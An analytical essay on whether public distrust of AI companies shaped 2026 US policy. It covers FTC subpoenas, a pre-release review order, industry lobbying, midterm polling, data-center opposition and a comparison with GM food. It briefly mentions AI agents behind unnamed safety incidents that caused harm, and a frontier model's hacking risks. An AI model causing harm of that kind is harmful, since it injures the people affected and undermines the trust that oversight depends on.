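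By this account, an official's own concerns and an accident started the inquiry. Public distrust was high at the time, but it had been high for years. In October, when the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. The poll shows that the inquiry was in line with public opinion, but not that public opinion caused it. Internal FTC papers citing consumer complaints would be better evidence of a causal link.

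Ferguson's public reasoning was about responsibility. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* quotes him rejecting the idea that agents "break loose" with wills of their own. He argued that records showed the agents carrying out instructions, so their developers should answer for any harm. He also suggested that the FTC could use its power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches, which would punish one kind of corporate secrecy.

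The investigation may therefore uncover information that developers would never publish. The public may not see it, because the FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.

State attorneys general have more reason to respond to public opinion, since most are elected. Eight of them sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's subpoenas, alleging breaches of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. But a judge will decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and the company's unpopularity does not prove that it did.

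### Why pre-release review began

Alarm about hacking is the most likely reason for the federal review of frontier models before release. ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) says concerns over Anthropic's Mythos model triggered the June executive order, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) also describes the order as a response to cyber risks.

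Public doubt about AI companies cannot easily explain the sudden change in policy, because Pew found the same level of doubt in February 2026 as in 2024. The administration had resisted regulating AI, but it signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Lobbying better explains why the order was so mild. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competing with China. Andrew Lee wrote in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (2026) that Silicon Valley had objected by phone in the hours before the ceremony. On 29 May, Lee concluded that the industry had won. Four days later Trump signed a version that shortened the review period but kept the classified testing, so the industry won only in part.

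The secrecy of the review is also evidence that distrust was not a major cause, because a government that wanted to calm a suspicious public would normally publicize what it was doing.

The accord that Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September looks more like a response to the public. He signed it openly, with executives present, nine days after a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults ended. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. An Anthropic researcher's resignation had also put the danger in the news that month. But the accord is unenforceable, so the public's concern may have led only to a ceremony, rather than to a testing programme as security officials' concern did.

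### Companies protecting their standing

Distrust can hurt a company without any new law, because unpopular companies have more trouble recruiting staff, finding sites and keeping political allies. In the Veleonis poll, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon had an average net favourability of +20 points, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each had a negative rating, between −20 and −42 points.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to the political network Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. He withdrew the second donation after many OpenAI employees objected to the network's part in defeating Alex Bores, a New York politician who had written a state AI law. His concession shows the power of staff whom the company would struggle to replace. Members of the public with the same complaint had no such leverage over him.

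Companies can also respond to distrust by avoiding the people who distrust them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for small data center projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because of local opposition. Some of these would fall below the common 25-megawatt limit. Smaller data centers may bother neighbours less without giving them any new reason to trust the companies.

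### Many worried people, few votes

The September Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 55% of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. When respondents had to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. A politician might expect majorities like these to decide elections.

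Another September poll suggests otherwise. AI ranked last of 13 issues among the 1,502 registered voters surveyed, as Ashley Gold reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Bores's new organisation commissioned the poll and would surely have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more credible.

People can also think AI is extremely dangerous without making it a priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, notes that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank the issue as important. This group makes up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Some may believe that no politician can help, and others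 may not have meant their answer very seriously, since answering a pollster has no consequences for them.

A politician might ignore such a majority because siding with it can lose votes. Suppose 70,000 voters in a district want mandatory testing of frontier models and 20,000 oppose it. Only 2% of the supporters would choose a candidate on this issue, while 10% of the opponents would, perhaps because they work for technology companies or own shares in them. A candidate who backs testing would gain 1,400 votes and lose 2,000.

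The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that when a policy spreads its benefits thinly over millions of people, each has little reason to spend time or money fighting for it. A few companies with billions of dollars at stake, however, have a strong reason to hire lobbyists. These companies also influence details that few voters follow, such as who pays an auditor.

In 2026, AI companies or their leaders helped fund groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and is backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Leading the Future, funded in part by OpenAI's Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Voters who distrusted both OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore find people linked to one of the companies on each side.

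The side that spent more did not always win. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores in his primary, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost. Overall, 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed won, as did 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. But Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its win rate is weak evidence of its influence on voters. Its donations may still have made the winners more receptive to it.

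### What the midterms changed

AI had been gaining importance even before the election campaign. In January 2026 the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI's importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year, though it still ranked only 29th of 39. By November, 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor.

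The exit poll is consistent with the low rankings because a voter can call several things a "major factor" but rank only one first. The question also combined AI with data centers, so people who cared only about their electricity bills could say yes. A poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

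It is uncertain whether opposition to data centers won seats for Democrats. The August survey in Talking Points Memo found that 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Some link between opposing data centers and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers controlled for party loyalty, ideology and demographics. But anger about prices might lead people to oppose both data centers and the president's party, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers". FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that a professor whose university had polled the state warned against a simple explanation of the result there. Better evidence would be a larger swing to Democrats in districts with a planned data center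 than in similar districts without one.

Politicians will act on what they believe about the election, even if they are wrong. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's spending. If he is right, the midterms have made a vaguely held opinion more powerful, because politicians in close seats don't want to risk finding out how many people base their vote on it.

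The most immediate effect is likely to be on investigations. Democrats will control congressional committees from January, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (2026). Committees could demand test results from developers and the secret review framework from the White House. They don't need the president's signature, although the White House could fight them in court.

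Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than Democrats have won. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed to this threshold after the election. Opponents can block a strict law by persuading only a minority of senators, or the president. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, will join the House. They may improve the drafting of a federal bill, but they can't remove these obstacles. Anthropic's draft bill could matter more than the polls if senators need a text that part of the industry will accept.

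### Genetically modified food

Distrust can also do harm if it stops a useful technology or makes politicians ignore sound advice. An essay in IPS Journal uses genetically modified (GM) food as a warning to the AI industry. In 2014, 37% of Americans thought such food was safe, compared with about 88% of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. By 2020, 27% of Americans thought so. The fall may be misleading, because the later survey let people say they did not know enough, and about a third chose that answer.

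European governments acted on the public's doubts about GM food. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, and around 1999 several British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food, though no law required it. Europeans had recently come to doubt official assurances about food because of BSE, so the distrust a regulator had earned over BSE probably spread to GM food.

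American distrust of genetically modified (GM) food had much less effect. More than 90% of the maize and soybeans grown in the United States are genetically modified, although only a minority of Americans say GM food is safe. Organised interests usually prevail over weakly held opinions, and in this case farmers and seed companies had a large stake in the crops, while few shoppers voted on the issue.

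Public distrust of Golden Rice probably kept it from some children who needed it. Scientists designed the rice around 2000 to provide vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers and campaigners sued. Opposition caused only part of the long delay, because early versions also provided too little vitamin A.

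Distrust also weakened sound oversight. The European Food Safety Authority concluded that MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, was as safe as ordinary maize, yet France and Germany banned farmers from growing it. Similarly, an AI safety agency might correctly clear a model that helps doctors, but politicians might still block it because voters do not trust the agency.

The comparison is limited because most scientists thought GM food was safe, while there is no such agreement about frontier AI, and some of the people who build it think it could kill everyone. Distrust of GM food was therefore mostly a mistake about safety, although some people objected for other reasons, such as the power of seed companies. Distrust of AI developers may turn out to be right. Delay also has different consequences, since a government can approve a safe crop a few years late, but nobody can recall a dangerous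 model once its parameters are on the internet.

Restrictions do the most harm when they ignore how safe the product is. A 25-megawatt limit on data centers applies equally to computers used to search for cancer drugs and those used to train a reckless company's next model.
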